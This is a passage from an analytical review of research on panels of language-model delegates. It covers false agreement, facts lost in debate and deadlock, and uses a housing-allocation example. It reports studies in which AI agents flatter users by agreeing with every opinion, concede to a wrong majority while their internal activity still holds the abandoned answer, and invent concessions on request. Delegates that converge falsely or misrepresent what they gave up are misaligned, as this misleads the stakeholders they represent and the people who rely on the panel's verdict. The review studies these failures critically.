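Flechtner applied the index to groups of five language-model agents on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, including climate policy and healthcare. He used five families of models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.5, in 11 configurations. In 660 of the 1,980 runs, which served as controls, the agents answered the survey twice with no discussion in between. In the other 1,320, they discussed the topic for two rounds between the surveys, with either a brief instruction to deliberate or a detailed one that asked for reasons,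 respect and engagement with others' arguments.

The discussions scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure of justification, respect and similar qualities, close to the 2.98 for a human event. But with the detailed instruction, the index rose by only about 0.029, compared with 0.099 in the human assemblies. With the brief instruction, the gain was even smaller and not reliably different from zero.

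The models' average gain of 0.029 is itself uncertain. The corrected significance test gives p = 0.015, which would normally count as evidence of an effect, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.004 to 0.076 and so includes zero. The interval for the human gain is also wide, from 0.026 to 0.196, and overlaps with the models' interval. The study therefore supports the conclusion that the models gain little or nothing on average better than it supports a precise ratio between their gain and people's.

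The average also hides differences between topics. The index rose by about 0.24 on what to do about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. It fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala, Sweden, two topics on which values were more in dispute. With only 12 topics, this pattern is suggestive at best, but it is discouraging for moral panels, which would mostly face disputes over values.

Flechtner attributes much of the problem to a lack of initial disagreement. The average distance between agents' survey answers was about 6.5, compared with 18.8 for people. Mixing models from different families raised the agents' average only to about 9.5. Discussion brought people slightly closer together, by 1.21, and moved the agents slightly further apart, by 0.26 to 0.37. In the transcripts, agents elaborated on a common position and seldom defended incompatible ones.

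A group that starts with such similar views may also have little inconsistency to remove, because its members' reasons and choices already match, so a small gain in the index could partly reflect a high starting score.

In Flechtner's persona-prompt pilot, assigning the agents different viewpoints raised the starting distance to 27.7 but didn't improve the index, whose estimated change (−0.058) was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Agents came to agree more about the considerations (by 0.066) but not about the policies (−0.008). People had converged on both, by 0.077 on considerations and 0.104 on policies. Flechtner concludes that the agents were adjusting their reasons to fit their conclusions.

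The pilot provides only limited evidence because it covered just 60 deliberations on three topics. The agents were also instructed to adopt their viewpoint "consistently in both survey responses and deliberation contributions", so an agent that kept its policy ranking may simply have been following instructions. Keeping the ranking may even be correct for a stakeholder's delegate, since nobody has authorised it to give up the stakeholder's position.

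### Discussion without an audience

All these studies compare agents before and after a discussion, or alone and in a group. Testing whether the exchange itself matters also requires a control group of agents who do everything except hear the others. Jang, Min and colleagues included this control in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, a Korean study from September 2026. They used six models, including GPT-6-sol, DeepSeek-V4.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5, with extended reasoning switched off.

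The researchers gave agents the profiles of fictional Korean citizens and put them in groups of six, with three on each side of a policy question. Each agent spoke once in each of three rounds, and between 35 and 50 per cent changed sides. In the control, called a "sealed monologue", each agent saw only its own earlier contributions. For five of the six models, groups ended with nearly the same balance of opinion whether or not the agents could see one another's contributions. Asking the question again, with no discussion or monologue, changed some answers but left the groups close to an even split.

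The other agents changed the result by about 0.32 agents per room beyond the variation between repeated runs, mostly on one question about how to solve environmental problems. But much of the movement came from the agents' own contributions.

On six of seven questions, the agents' starting positions also made little difference. Groups that began unanimous on either side or evenly split ended close together. This is more worrying for a panel than the monologue result, because if the housing panel's answer depends mainly on the model that plays the delegates, changing who sits on the panel may change the transcript more than the decision.

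Designers can limit how far delegates move from their starting positions by restating each position in a single line. This sharply reduced movement in every model. It protects the stakeholder's position, but it also undermines the purpose of the discussion by making the delegate less likely to respond to a good argument.

Jang and colleagues then compared agents with a panel of citizens that South Korea convened in 2017 to decide whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among panel members who chose a side, support for resuming was 57.0 per cent at the start, 59.3 per cent after they had studied the issue and 59.2 per cent after a three-day discussion. The researchers built 498 agents for each model from the survey records of real respondents. After the simulated discussion, all six models had a majority for halting construction, and sealed monologues again gave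 similar results.

The real session included experts and moderators, so three short rounds reproduce little of it. The agents also had only five facts about each respondent, such as age and party. The comparison is stronger evidence against using such agents to forecast public opinion than against AI panels in general.

In a further test, which bears more directly on how delegates treat reasons, each agent read an argument against its position with one of several labels attached. In every model, fewer agents changed sides when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no source. When it was labelled as the agent's own earlier statement, between 81 and 93 per cent changed sides. Wang and Koch likewise found that models gave more weight to views presented as their own previous judgments.

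### Whether a panel has to reason like people

Flechtner concludes that language models can support human deliberation but should not yet take part as members whose own reasoning carries weight. He would let them summarise information, translate, help with moderation, or suggest considerations that a person may have missed, but people would still decide which reasons were good.

One could reply that a panel need not imitate people to reason well, and that a panel of ethical theories isn't meant to reproduce a citizens' assembly. On this view, it isn't a flaw that the agents start closer together than citizens do, or that they change their reasons before their conclusions. Flechtner limits his claim to ordinary models with standard prompts, and to a tradition in democratic theory that values shared reasoning. Someone who only wants to combine existing preferences accurately would judge a panel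 differently.

This answer works well for the comparisons with human assemblies but poorly for the other results, which show failures by standards that don't depend on resembling people. A sound judgment about blame shouldn't depend on who speaks first, and an argument doesn't become better when it is labeled as the listener's own. If delegates reach the same result without hearing one another, their discussion can't be what justifies it.

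The reply also doesn't show that a panel reasons well. Its defenders would need a test that doesn't rely on human behaviour or an answer key. They could give delegates a relevant new argument and an irrelevant one of equal length, and check whether only the first changes their judgment. They could also reverse the speaking order and check whether the verdict stays the same. A panel that passed such tests would have a claim to be taken seriously even if no citizens' assembly behaved like it. The present evidence favours Flechtner's restriction, mainly because of these failures and less because of the small gain in his index.

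Under his restriction, delegates could still debate each other to produce arguments for people to examine. In the Korean study, agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave during a debate, and most gave reasons for both sides. Jang and colleagues see this as the more promising use, but they had no benchmark for checking whether the arguments reflected what real groups would argue.

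Other designs leave the judgment to people. The model can draft statements for them to vote on, as the Habermas Machine does, or manage their conversation. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) sets up an experiment in which 138 groups of three people choose whom to hire. In this "hidden profile" task, members have to pool their information to find the best candidate. The model summarises the discussion and prompts either individuals or the whole group, but it never sees the candidates' qualities, so it can't steer the group towards its own answer.

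Agents in a supporting role still need to disagree. People who discussed ethics with the personas in *Ethics Training Agents* expected to have their ideas challenged, but the agents seemed to agree with every opinion, whatever their assigned persona. Participants found this comfortable, but they got less from the different personas as the discussion went on. They also said that objections from an agent would hurt less than objections from a classmate, but the agents objected too little for this to help much.

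## False agreement

False agreement occurs when delegates converge although their assigned viewpoints still conflict. If delegates object too little, a panel can be unanimous on a question that still divides the parties they represent. The votes alone don't reveal false agreement, because delegates that compromised or changed their minds for good reason can cast the same votes.

Suppose all five housing delegates vote for option B, the weighted lottery. The long-waiting families' delegate first preferred C, longest wait first. If it has compromised, it still prefers C but accepts B because C has no chance of winning. If it has changed its mind for a good reason, it has learned something that changes which option best fits its values. For example, the housing office may have pointed out that under C every vacant flat would go to single people who have waited 15 years, so the families would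 do better in a lottery. In false agreement, the delegate says that a lottery is fairest to everyone and stops mentioning the years of waiting, although nobody has given it a reason the families would accept.

### Two tests

Two questions help to separate these cases.

| | Does the delegate still rank the options by its assigned values? | Can it say what it gave up? |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise | Yes, and C is still first | Yes: priority for long waits |
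| Being convinced | Yes, but a new reason has moved B to the top | It gave up nothing, but it can name the reason |
| False agreement | No | No |

A delegate's account of what it gave up in a debate is unreliable, because a language model can easily invent a concession when asked for one. A safer check would be to give a fresh copy of the delegate its original instructions, plus any new facts or arguments from the discussion, and have it rank the options without seeing the votes. If the copy ranks C first while the delegate on the panel describes B as the families' preference, the agreement is probably false. The check won't catch a model that misrepresents the families from the start, because both copies will make the same mistake.

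The tone of a transcript cannot replace these tests. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models debate 50 opinion questions, with instructions to make each reply friendly, neutral or hostile. When copies of GPT-5.6 Terra debated in pairs, they reported strong agreement in 92.3 per cent of friendly replies and 16.7 per cent of hostile ones. Yet in every set-up, including those that mixed models, the debaters kept their original answer in more than 90 per cent of comparisons. A designer could therefore make a panel sound harmonious or divided by editing one line of the prompt.

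An agent can also change its answer while part of its original reasoning remains. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) gave four open models factual questions with an unstated middle step, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located?" Each model answered alone, read the same wrong answer from three scripted agents, and answered again. Qwen3.5-4B adopted the wrong answer 8 per cent of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 90 per cent. Gemma 4 and a larger Qwen model fell in between.

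The researchers then decoded the models' internal activity at the moment they gave the majority's answer. In three of the four models, the middle step of the abandoned answer (Spain, in the example) showed up clearly more often than an unrelated name. In Llama it barely showed up until the researchers hid the model's own earlier answer. This is a reason not to count every agent that joins the majority as persuaded, though it doesn't establish that the models privately believed their first answers, and a fact about geography is not a moral viewpoint.

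### Shared models and lost debates

*Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) identifies two causes of false agreement. The delegates may all run on one model, whose training favours the same answer whatever role it plays. Delegates with minority views may also give way during the debate because the majority's arguments sound compelling, which Sela calls "debate capture".

A designer can start to separate the causes by recording every delegate's ranking before the debate. If the families' delegate already puts the lottery first, the fault lies in the model or the persona prompt, since no other delegate has influenced it yet. If it changes its ranking later, capture is only one possible explanation, because the agents in the Korean study drifted in much the same way without input from other agents.

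*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) offers another sign that agents change their views for reasons besides persuasion. In the classic mathematical models of opinion change, people average their views with other people's, so a group can't end up outside the range where it began. Two agents that start at 3 and 5 on a scale might settle on 4, but never on 6. Agents from some language model families did move outside their starting range, which averaging one another's opinions can't explain.

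Running the delegates on different models addresses the first cause, and keeping them apart when they make their final judgments addresses the second. Qian's results suggest that newer models give way less often than the idea of capture implies. But those models were stating their own opinions, not an assigned party's, and they agreed with most of what they heard even without a friendly instruction.

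### Facts that drop out of the discussion

Delegates may also converge because they have stopped mentioning the facts that divided them. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracked this in 710 moral quarrels from an internet forum and 1,044 news stories. GPT-5 broke each case into short facts, about 12 per quarrel and 16 per story, and marked those that could affect the judgment, about eight per case.

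Each agent received some of the facts and an assigned answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the writer of the post was wrong. Between them, the agents had all the facts. They wrote opening statements that were supposed to include everything they had been given, then revised them over three rounds. In one arrangement, every agent read all the others' statements. In two more, a chain and a branching tree, agents read only their neighbours'. After each round, GPT-5 checked which facts still appeared in at least one statement. The table gives the percentage of decision-relevant facts that remained after all three rounds.

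| Model | Ethics, all connected | Ethics, chain | News, all connected | News, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5 | 36.0 | 32.2 | 27.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7 | 77.5 | 64.8 | 63.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 78.3 | 78.1 | 71.5 | 70.9 |

GPT-4.1 had the worst losses, 72 to 73 per cent, on news stories in the chain and the tree. The prompt for later rounds contained the agents' latest statements but not the original facts, so once every agent had omitted a fact, they could not recover it.

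Some of this loss occurred because the later statements had to fit into one paragraph. To measure how much, Wan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 agents revise their statements on the news stories without reading anyone else's. These agents lost 19.2 per cent of the decision-relevant facts, while agents in a full discussion lost 67.8 per cent, so most of the loss came from the interaction. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 also wrote much shorter summaries than the other two models, which may be why it lost the most.

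The paper's scores for individual agents look even worse, at 18 to 39 per cent on the fully connected ethics cases, but they exaggerate the loss. Each score is the number of facts an agent kept divided by the number it either started with or now mentions, so an agent's score falls when it learns something from another agent.

In one of the paper's examples, a woman's boyfriend has let his passport expire before a trip they have both paid for. She has reminded him several times and plans to say nothing more. One agent started with six facts and the assigned view that she was wrong. It finally mentioned two of those facts and one new one, for a score of 2/7, or 28.6 per cent. It concluded that her choice wasn't wrong.

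Wan and colleagues suspect that the agent changed its mind because it no longer had the facts. By the two tests above, though, this is not a clear case of false agreement. In its last statement, the agent explains the change by saying that after so many reminders she may let him take the consequences. It also says that it would still have preferred one final warning.

### Measuring the loss of disagreement

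To measure how far the agents' answers converged, Wan and colleagues use stance entropy,

H = −Σ p(θ) log p(θ),

where p(θ) is the share of agents giving answer θ, here yes or no. With logarithms to base 2, four agents that split evenly have an entropy of 1. If one of them changes sides, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy falls to 0.31 + 0.50, or 0.81. Once all four agree, it is 0. In the GPT-4.1 groups, entropy fell steadily from round to round.

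A fall in entropy doesn't by itself show that agreement is false, because entropy would also fall if a good argument had persuaded everyone. The convergence is more suspicious because facts went missing. GPT-5 judged that the facts left after three rounds would give a seriously misleading picture of 64.5 per cent of the quarrels and 58.4 per cent of the news stories.

The discussions also led to worse moral judgments. In a separate test, Wan and colleagues used quarrels on which almost everyone had agreed and which a single model had judged correctly from the full story. After discussion, the agents' majority verdict was wrong in 19.2 per cent of them. The test included only cases the single model got right, so discussion could not have improved on its verdicts. The agents also began with partial information and assigned answers, so facts lost during discussion may not explain all the errors.

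The evidence that a shared model caused the convergence is weaker. In 59 to 76 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the arrangement, the majority's final answer matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly. Wan and colleagues interpret this as a pull towards the model's prior leaning. But the model had the whole story when it was asked directly, so a panel that had combined its facts well would often have reached the same answer.

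Telling agents to be stubborn kept entropy much higher but barely changed how many facts survived. A panel can therefore keep both sides of a disagreement and still lose much of the information needed to argue about it.

### A different model for each viewpoint

In Wan and colleagues' test on the news stories, a group that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8 per cent of the decision-relevant facts, while a group of three GPT versions kept 35.7 per cent. But groups made up entirely of Gemini 3 or of Qwen 3.5 kept more than the mixed group, so the gain probably came from using models that omit fewer facts rather than from mixing models.

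Sela's April 2026 experiment with a system called the AI Council is better evidence for mixing models, although it measured votes rather than factual accuracy. Sela ran 120 deliberations on two policy questions: how child welfare services should balance keeping families together with keeping children safe, and how cities should make housing affordable. In each deliberation, three agents each argued for one option over three rounds. Seven evaluators, each assigned a value such as security, pragmatism or simplicity, then read the debate and ranked the options without seeing one another's rankings.

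For each question, Sela ran 25 deliberations in which every agent used Mistral-7B and 35 in which each evaluator used a different model, all with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Sela's measure, first-choice concentration, is based on v, the number of evaluators who chose the most popular option. With seven evaluators and three options, the reported values correspond to

(v − 7/3) / (7 − 7/3),

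which gives 14.3 per cent for a 3–2–2 split and 100 per cent for unanimity. The table shows the average concentration in per cent. Its last column uses a weighting method described below.

| Question | One model | Different models | Different models, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 70.9 | 46.1 | 40.8 |
| Housing | 46.0 | 22.9 | 26.6 |

When panels used a mix of models instead of a single one, the largest bloc shrank from an average of 5.6 evaluators to 4.5 on child welfare, and from 4.5 to 3.4 on housing. The recommendations changed too. On the housing question, public housing won 23 of the 25 single-model runs but only 12 of the 35 mixed runs, where rent control won 15.

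The new disagreements may not have represented the assigned values. Seven evaluators choosing at random would have an average concentration of 28.8 per cent, and the mixed panel was even more divided than that on housing. The evaluators weren't choosing at random, since the one assigned pragmatism chose public housing in 91 per cent of runs, but low concentration alone doesn't show that delegates are faithful to their viewpoints.

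Three of the evaluators had the same value, security, but behaved differently. On child welfare, the one running on Gemma 2 consistently favoured established methods, while the one running on a Qwen coding model often drifted into arguments about performance. Sela counts this as evidence that mixing models produces diversity. It is also a drawback, because two delegates with the same viewpoint shouldn't disagree merely because they run on different models. Mixing models could replace some of a panel's false agreement with equally artificial disagreement.

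The comparison would be more convincing if Sela had also run single-model panels with each of the other models, because some of the difference could come from a peculiarity of Mistral-7B. The agents that argued for the options also used different models in the two set-ups, so the evaluators read different debates.

### Weighting delegates by coherence

Sela also tried giving less influence to evaluators that strayed from their values. Claude Sonnet 4 read each evaluator's reasoning and a definition of its assigned value, but not its vote. It then scored how well the reasoning reflected that value, from 0 to 1. The program multiplied the evaluator's Borda points by this score.

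On child welfare, nearly every viewpoint favoured an intensive programme to keep families together. The evaluators for pragmatism and simplicity usually agreed, but their coherence scores averaged only 0.59 and 0.61. Reducing their influence gave the dissenters more weight and lowered concentration.

On housing, the two most coherent evaluators, performance (0.95) and risk tolerance (0.86), usually favoured deregulation. Pragmatism (0.63) leaned towards public housing and simplicity (0.61) towards rent control. Each pair has two votes under equal voting, but weighting by coherence gives the first pair 1.81 votes and the second 1.24. Concentration therefore rose slightly, though the increase was not statistically significant in Sela's test, which looked only for a decrease. The weighting still changed the winner under the Borda count in 19 of the 35 runs.

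The scores were fairly repeatable, and GPT-5.2 ranked the evaluators similarly. But an evaluator may score well because its favoured option is easy to describe in the language of its value, or because it runs on a more capable model. The tenants' association shouldn't lose influence over the flats because its delegate runs on a weaker model than the caseworkers' delegate. Sela recommends reporting both the weighted and unweighted results. If a panel has to return a verdict, it would be fairer to repair or replace the incoherent delegate before the vote.

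Sela also used the scores to look for false agreement. When two viewpoints that should conflict chose the same option, Sela called the agreement "genuine" if both evaluators reasoned coherently and "suspect" if at least one did not. On child welfare, 21 per cent of the expected conflicts ended in genuine agreement and 21 per cent in suspect agreement. On housing, the figures were 10.5 per cent and 7.6 per cent. An agreement labelled "genuine" may still be false, since a capable model could write a coherent security argument for whichever option it already favoured.

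Three earlier designs failed. In the first, evaluators read summaries of everyone's criticisms and switched to whichever option nobody had criticised, even if none of them had originally supported it. In the second, they read only the criticisms from an opposing viewpoint, but a single criticism was enough to make them abandon their position. In the third, they reread their own reasoning to check that it matched their values, and none changed its vote in ten runs. Sela concludes that models of this size either hold their position or give it up completely. This supports having someone other than the delegate check for false agreement.

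The study has a single author, covers two policy questions and uses small models. Sela expects the most advanced models to weigh counter-arguments with more nuance. Sela also attributes the remaining agreement on child welfare to capture, because rewriting the options to sound more balanced didn't reduce it. However, no evaluators ranked the options without reading a debate, and the favoured programme offered smaller caseloads and more help per family, so several of the assigned values may really have supported it.

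### When a disagreement should end

A panel can also keep a disagreement that good reasons should have ended. Suppose the tenants' association opposes the lottery only because it believes that losing the draw sends a household to the bottom of the list. The housing office then produces the rules, under which losing households keep their place. If the association's delegate still makes the same objection, the remaining disagreement rests on a misunderstanding.

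Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, therefore treat both refusing to change position and giving way too easily as failures. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen 2.5, and scored debates on whether agents changed position for stated reasons, responded to one another and shared influence. On exam questions where most agents began with a wrong answer, high-scoring debates recovered the right one 74 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for low-scoring ones.

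One of their measures, balance, penalises sudden convergence. It equals 1 minus the largest fall in disagreement in any single round divided by the total fall. If disagreement vanishes in one round, balance is 0. If it disappears in three equal steps, balance is about 0.67. A low score is a useful warning, but sudden agreement can be legitimate. For example, the housing office's rules could properly settle the dispute about the lottery in a single round.

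*ECMR* (2026) proposes a different warning, based on whether agents agree for independent reasons. Its risk score is

r = g(1 − H)(1 − I),

where g measures how concentrated the answers are, H how varied the support for them is, and I how independent the evidence is. Suppose all the housing delegates choose B, so that g is 1. If they all repeat the housing office's argument, H and I might both be 0.1, and the risk is 0.81. If each defends B from its own party's concerns, H and I might both be 0.8, and the risk falls to 0.04. This suits a panel of stakeholders, whose concerns ought to differ, but it would also flag delegates that had all accepted one decisive fact.

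Automatically favouring dissenters does not solve the problem either. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) notes that debate can expose errors as well as suppress correct minorities. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) cites an experiment in which a language model read whole debates and could overturn the majority's answer. Only 42.7 per cent of its reversals were correct, so it did more harm than good. Moral questions have no answer key, so a moral panel's reversals could not be checked in this way.

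A panel can at least keep the rankings from before the debate and require a reason for every change. When a stakeholder's delegate changes its ranking, the charity can put the reason to the people that delegate represents. If the families hear that they would do better in a lottery and still want whoever has waited longest to come first, their delegate should go back to supporting C.

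## Deadlock

If the families' delegate goes back to supporting C, the panel may have nothing to recommend. A panel is deadlocked when its procedure yields no judgment or never ends. This requires both disagreement and a combination rule that can't turn the delegates' positions into one output. With a vote, the panel can reach a verdict even when the delegates disagree about everything.

### Five forms of deadlock

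A panel can tie with only two delegates and two options. If the caseworkers' delegate votes for A and the families' delegate votes for C, the vote count favors neither option.

A majority cycle needs three delegates and three options. Suppose a smaller panel ranks the housing policies like this:

| Delegate | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | A | B | C |
| Housing office | B | C | A |
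| Families | C | A | B |

Two delegates prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no policy beats both of the others.

Under a unanimity rule, a single veto blocks a proposal. If the caseworkers accept one and the families refuse, the panel can't adopt it, no matter how many others support it.

A panel that argues can end up with more than one surviving set of arguments. This happens, for example, when an argument for prioritizing need and an argument for prioritizing waiting time attack each other.

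A debate can also continue without reaching agreement. *HCP-MAD* (2026), a method for making debates between models use less computation, checks whether two agents keep their own answers (AB, AB, AB) or keep swapping them (AB, BA, AB). Swapping can happen when both agents reply at once and each adopts the other's answer. In either case, the method ends the debate and passes the question to a later stage. Taking turns would prevent swapping, because the second agent would see that the first had already changed its answer, but it wouldn't help if neither agent ever changed its answer.

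Groups of language models seem to fail more often by agreeing too soon than by failing to settle on an answer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counts 1,913 records in which a group agreed too soon and 834 in which it kept switching or splitting among answers.

### Whether more viewpoints mean more deadlock

One objection to panels is that adding viewpoints makes them less able to decide. The argument runs as follows:

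1. Each new viewpoint adds objections to some options and removes none.
2. The panel can choose an option only if no delegate objects to it.
3. So each new viewpoint leaves the panel with the same options or fewer.
4. Once no options remain, the panel can't reach a judgment.

The first premise is often true, but a new delegate can also propose an option nobody had considered or supply a fact that answers an old objection. The second applies only to unanimity. Suppose each delegate independently has an 80 per cent chance of accepting a proposal. Under unanimity, a panel of five adopts it 33 per cent of the time and a panel of eleven 9 per cent. Under majority rule, the figures are 94 and 99 per cent, and a majority vote against the proposal is also a judgment.

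Majority rule gives the argument a little support when there are three options. If every ranking is equally likely, a cycle occurs 5.6 per cent of the time with three delegates and 6.9 per cent with five, but always less than 9 per cent of the time, however many delegates join. The fourth step also assumes that the panel has no fallback.

Deadlock also depends on whether delegates answer simultaneously or take turns. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, pairs of models that answered simultaneously still disagreed on 9.4 to 17.4 per cent of the quarrels after four rounds. When three models took turns, they agreed on virtually all of them. Taking turns probably explains most of the difference, since it also made pairs agree more often, but adding a third model clearly didn't produce deadlock.

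Debates between flexible delegates can also end in deadlock. In further debates from the same study, Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict more often than any other model, yet 28 to 31 per cent of its debates ended without agreement, roughly twice the rate for the 70B version.

The argument fits best where a panel does require unanimity. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) gave twelve agents the personas of the jurors in the film *12 Angry Men*, where one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit. The agents voted every twelve turns, and the program declared a hung jury if three votes in a row showed no change. Seventeen of the 18 runs ended in a hung jury. GPT-4o juries averaged about one changed vote per run. Telling Llama 4 Scout jurors to keep an open mind raised their average from two changed votes to six, but those juries still hung.

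The persona prompts always listed the arguments each juror should raise, and in most runs they also specified the juror's starting vote, so the agents may have held out partly because they were following instructions. The one jury that reached a verdict had no assigned starting votes. Ersoz attributes the rigidity to heavier training with human feedback, but comparing two models that differ in many other ways can't establish that.

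Changing the options can break this kind of deadlock. In *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026), three agents debated dilemmas as the person deciding, the party most affected and a third party. The agents ran on GPT-5.4-nano or GPT-4o. With a fixed list of actions, 6 per cent of debates ended in full agreement, and letting the agents propose new actions raised this only to 9 per cent. A moderator, also a language model, then drafted a compromise. No agent rejected it, but each wanted different changes, so full agreement fell to zero. Finally, the moderator wrote all the changes into one proposal and asked for a yes or no. All three agents accepted it in 78 of 82 debates.

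The reported success rate of 95 per cent excludes 18 debates that never produced a compromise to vote on. The improvement is still large, and it suggests that the list of options had blocked agreement more than the agents' values had. The four refusals came from parties whose interests suffered when the moderator met someone else's demand. Cooper and Velásquez warn that convergence of this kind "is not stakeholder consent". The process also gives the moderator a great deal of power over the wording, and vague wording could hide a remaining conflict.

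### Current practice as the fallback

Suppose the housing panel can recommend a change only if all five delegates agree, and otherwise the charity keeps using option C (longest wait first). The families and the tenants' association both score C at 10, higher than either alternative, so they do best by rejecting both, and C stays.

The other three delegates prefer both A and B to C, so C would lose a majority vote against either. Deadlock gives C's supporters what they want, so they don't need to win an argument or offer anything in return.

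Other fallbacks produce other winners from the same scores.

| If the panel doesn't agree | Who refuses every alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest need first (A) | Caseworkers, health service | A |
| Weighted lottery (B) | Housing office | B |
| Longest wait first (C) | Families, tenants' association | C |
| No flats allocated (everyone scores 0) | Nobody | B, the only option that all five prefer to the fallback |

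Each policy is some panel member's first choice, so if changes require unanimity, whichever policy is already in place will stay, because the member who prefers it will block any alternative. Whoever decides what happens when the panel can't agree therefore in effect chooses the policy, unless that fallback is bad for everyone.

One reason to protect current practice is that families who have waited eight years made plans around it, and a sudden change would defeat expectations that the charity encouraged. The families' delegate should make this argument to the panel, where the caseworkers can answer it. A unanimity rule lets the argument decide the outcome without anyone examining it, and would equally protect a practice that nobody had relied on.

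The charity could also keep C for people already on the list and use B for those who join later. The families and the tenants' association might accept this, since current applicants would lose nothing. But it would not help households already on the list that need a home urgently.

### Agreeing on a number

The housing delegates deadlock because they want different things. Groups of language models can also fail to agree when their goals don't conflict. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random starting number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to agree on one of the starting numbers. No agent had any reason to prefer its own. In each round, the agents proposed numbers with justifications, read one another's proposals and voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

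Of 600 runs, 41.6 per cent ended in valid agreement. The rate was 46.6 per cent for groups of four and 33.3 per cent for groups of sixteen. If the researchers ran each group size equally often, the rate for groups of eight would be about 45 per cent. Most failed runs stalled until time ran out, and few ended with the group settling on an invalid number.

The choice of model mattered more than group size. Qwen3-14B groups succeeded in 67.4 per cent of runs and Qwen3-8B groups in 15.8 per cent. Even with no saboteurs present, mentioning that there might be some lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent. A line of ordinary code could have solved the problem by having every agent adopt the lowest starting number.

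Other tests found that much larger groups could coordinate. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) describes how strongly agents follow the majority with a number β. As *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) sets out the model, an agent adopts the majority's opinion with probability

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where m is the majority's lead. In a group split 60 to 40, m is 0.2. If β is 2, each agent joins the majority with a probability of 69 per cent, so the majority tends to grow. If β is 0.8, the probability is 58 per cent, and the group drifts back towards an even split. Agreement requires β to be above 1. For Llama 3 70B, β fell to that level at about 50 agents, while for more capable models the limit was at least about 1,000. A panel of five is far below either figure. But a stakeholder's delegate isn't supposed to follow the majority, so a high β would be a fault in it.

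Methods from older computer science can also restore agreement. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar number game with fifteen cooperative agents on Llama 3.2 3B. Before each agent chose its next number, a filter removed the highest and lowest proposals it had received. Engineers designed such filters to cope with saboteurs, but this one helped even when there were none. With six values removed from each end, all ten trials ended in agreement, compared with six out of ten without the filter.

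On a moral panel, the same filter could discard the views of the people with the most at stake. If the housing delegates each proposed a percentage of flats to reserve for urgent need, and the caseworkers said 100 and the families 0, removing one value from each end would discard both proposals. The filter couldn't be applied to A, B and C at all, because they have no highest or lowest.

These experiments show that a designer can't rely on goodwill between agents to end a discussion, so a panel needs a time limit even when its delegates want the same thing. They don't measure how often delegates with conflicting values would deadlock. Conflict gives delegates a reason to hold out, but three policies are easier to coordinate on than 51 numbers, and software can count votes even if the delegates don't agree.

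Adding a reward doesn't close the gap. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) uses a game in which 36 agents must all choose the same colour. Each agent gets £0.20 if the group agrees on the colour that agent prefers, £0.15 if the group agrees on the other, and nothing if the group fails to agree, so every agent gains from any agreement. But when C is the fallback, the housing families lose from every agreement to change it, so refusing is a sensible choice for their delegate, not a failure to coordinate.

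### When to stop

A time limit can stop a discussion too early or too late, so some systems check whether the agents have reached agreement. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) has a model score their agreement from 0 to 1 after each round and uses the scores to decide when to stop. The paper presents this as a way to save computation, not to improve answers. In *Finding Common Ground*, Heller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used a separate agent to detect agreement in simulated decision conferences, meetings where stakeholders try to agree on recommendations. They report that this agent made the debates more efficient. Real decision conferences, which can also end in gridlock, have an impartial facilitator who manages the discussion and tries to resolve conflicts.

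A majority in one round may disappear in the next. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents answer a mathematical problem with 17, 17 and 13. After they read one another's reasoning, their answers become 13, 17 and 13. The paper's system, Aegean, accepts an answer only after enough agents have supported it for several rounds in a row. With a threshold of two agents and two rounds, the switch to 13 restarts the count, and Aegean accepts 13 if at least two agents still support it in round three.

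Waiting makes sense here because Ruan and colleagues assume that an agent that reads several solutions will produce one at least as good as the best of them. That assumption has some support in mathematics, but delegates on a moral panel may disagree about what makes one answer better than another. Even if a three-to-two majority stays stable for ten rounds, the two dissenters may have the better case.

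Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, argue that even unanimity is a poor reason to act. In their tests on questions with known answers, 23.9 per cent of the cases that began with disagreement ended with all the agents agreeing on a wrong answer. Their system averages the agents' stated probabilities and keeps every answer above a threshold. If one answer remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, it sends them to a human as a shortlist, and if none remain, a human reviews the whole case. The system flagged 81.9 per cent of the unanimous errors after the last round of debate, though simpler thresholds did about as well.

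The threshold comes from earlier questions with known correct answers, and a housing panel has no such questions. The charity could use its past decisions instead, but then the system would be most confident when it agreed with past practice, and C would have an advantage again.

### Who gains from each remedy

Every method of ending a deadlock helps some parties more than others. The table applies seven of these methods to the flats. The casting vote and the lottery break the first-choice tie between A and C, and the supermajority rule applies to a vote between B and current practice.

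| Remedy | Effect on the flats | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
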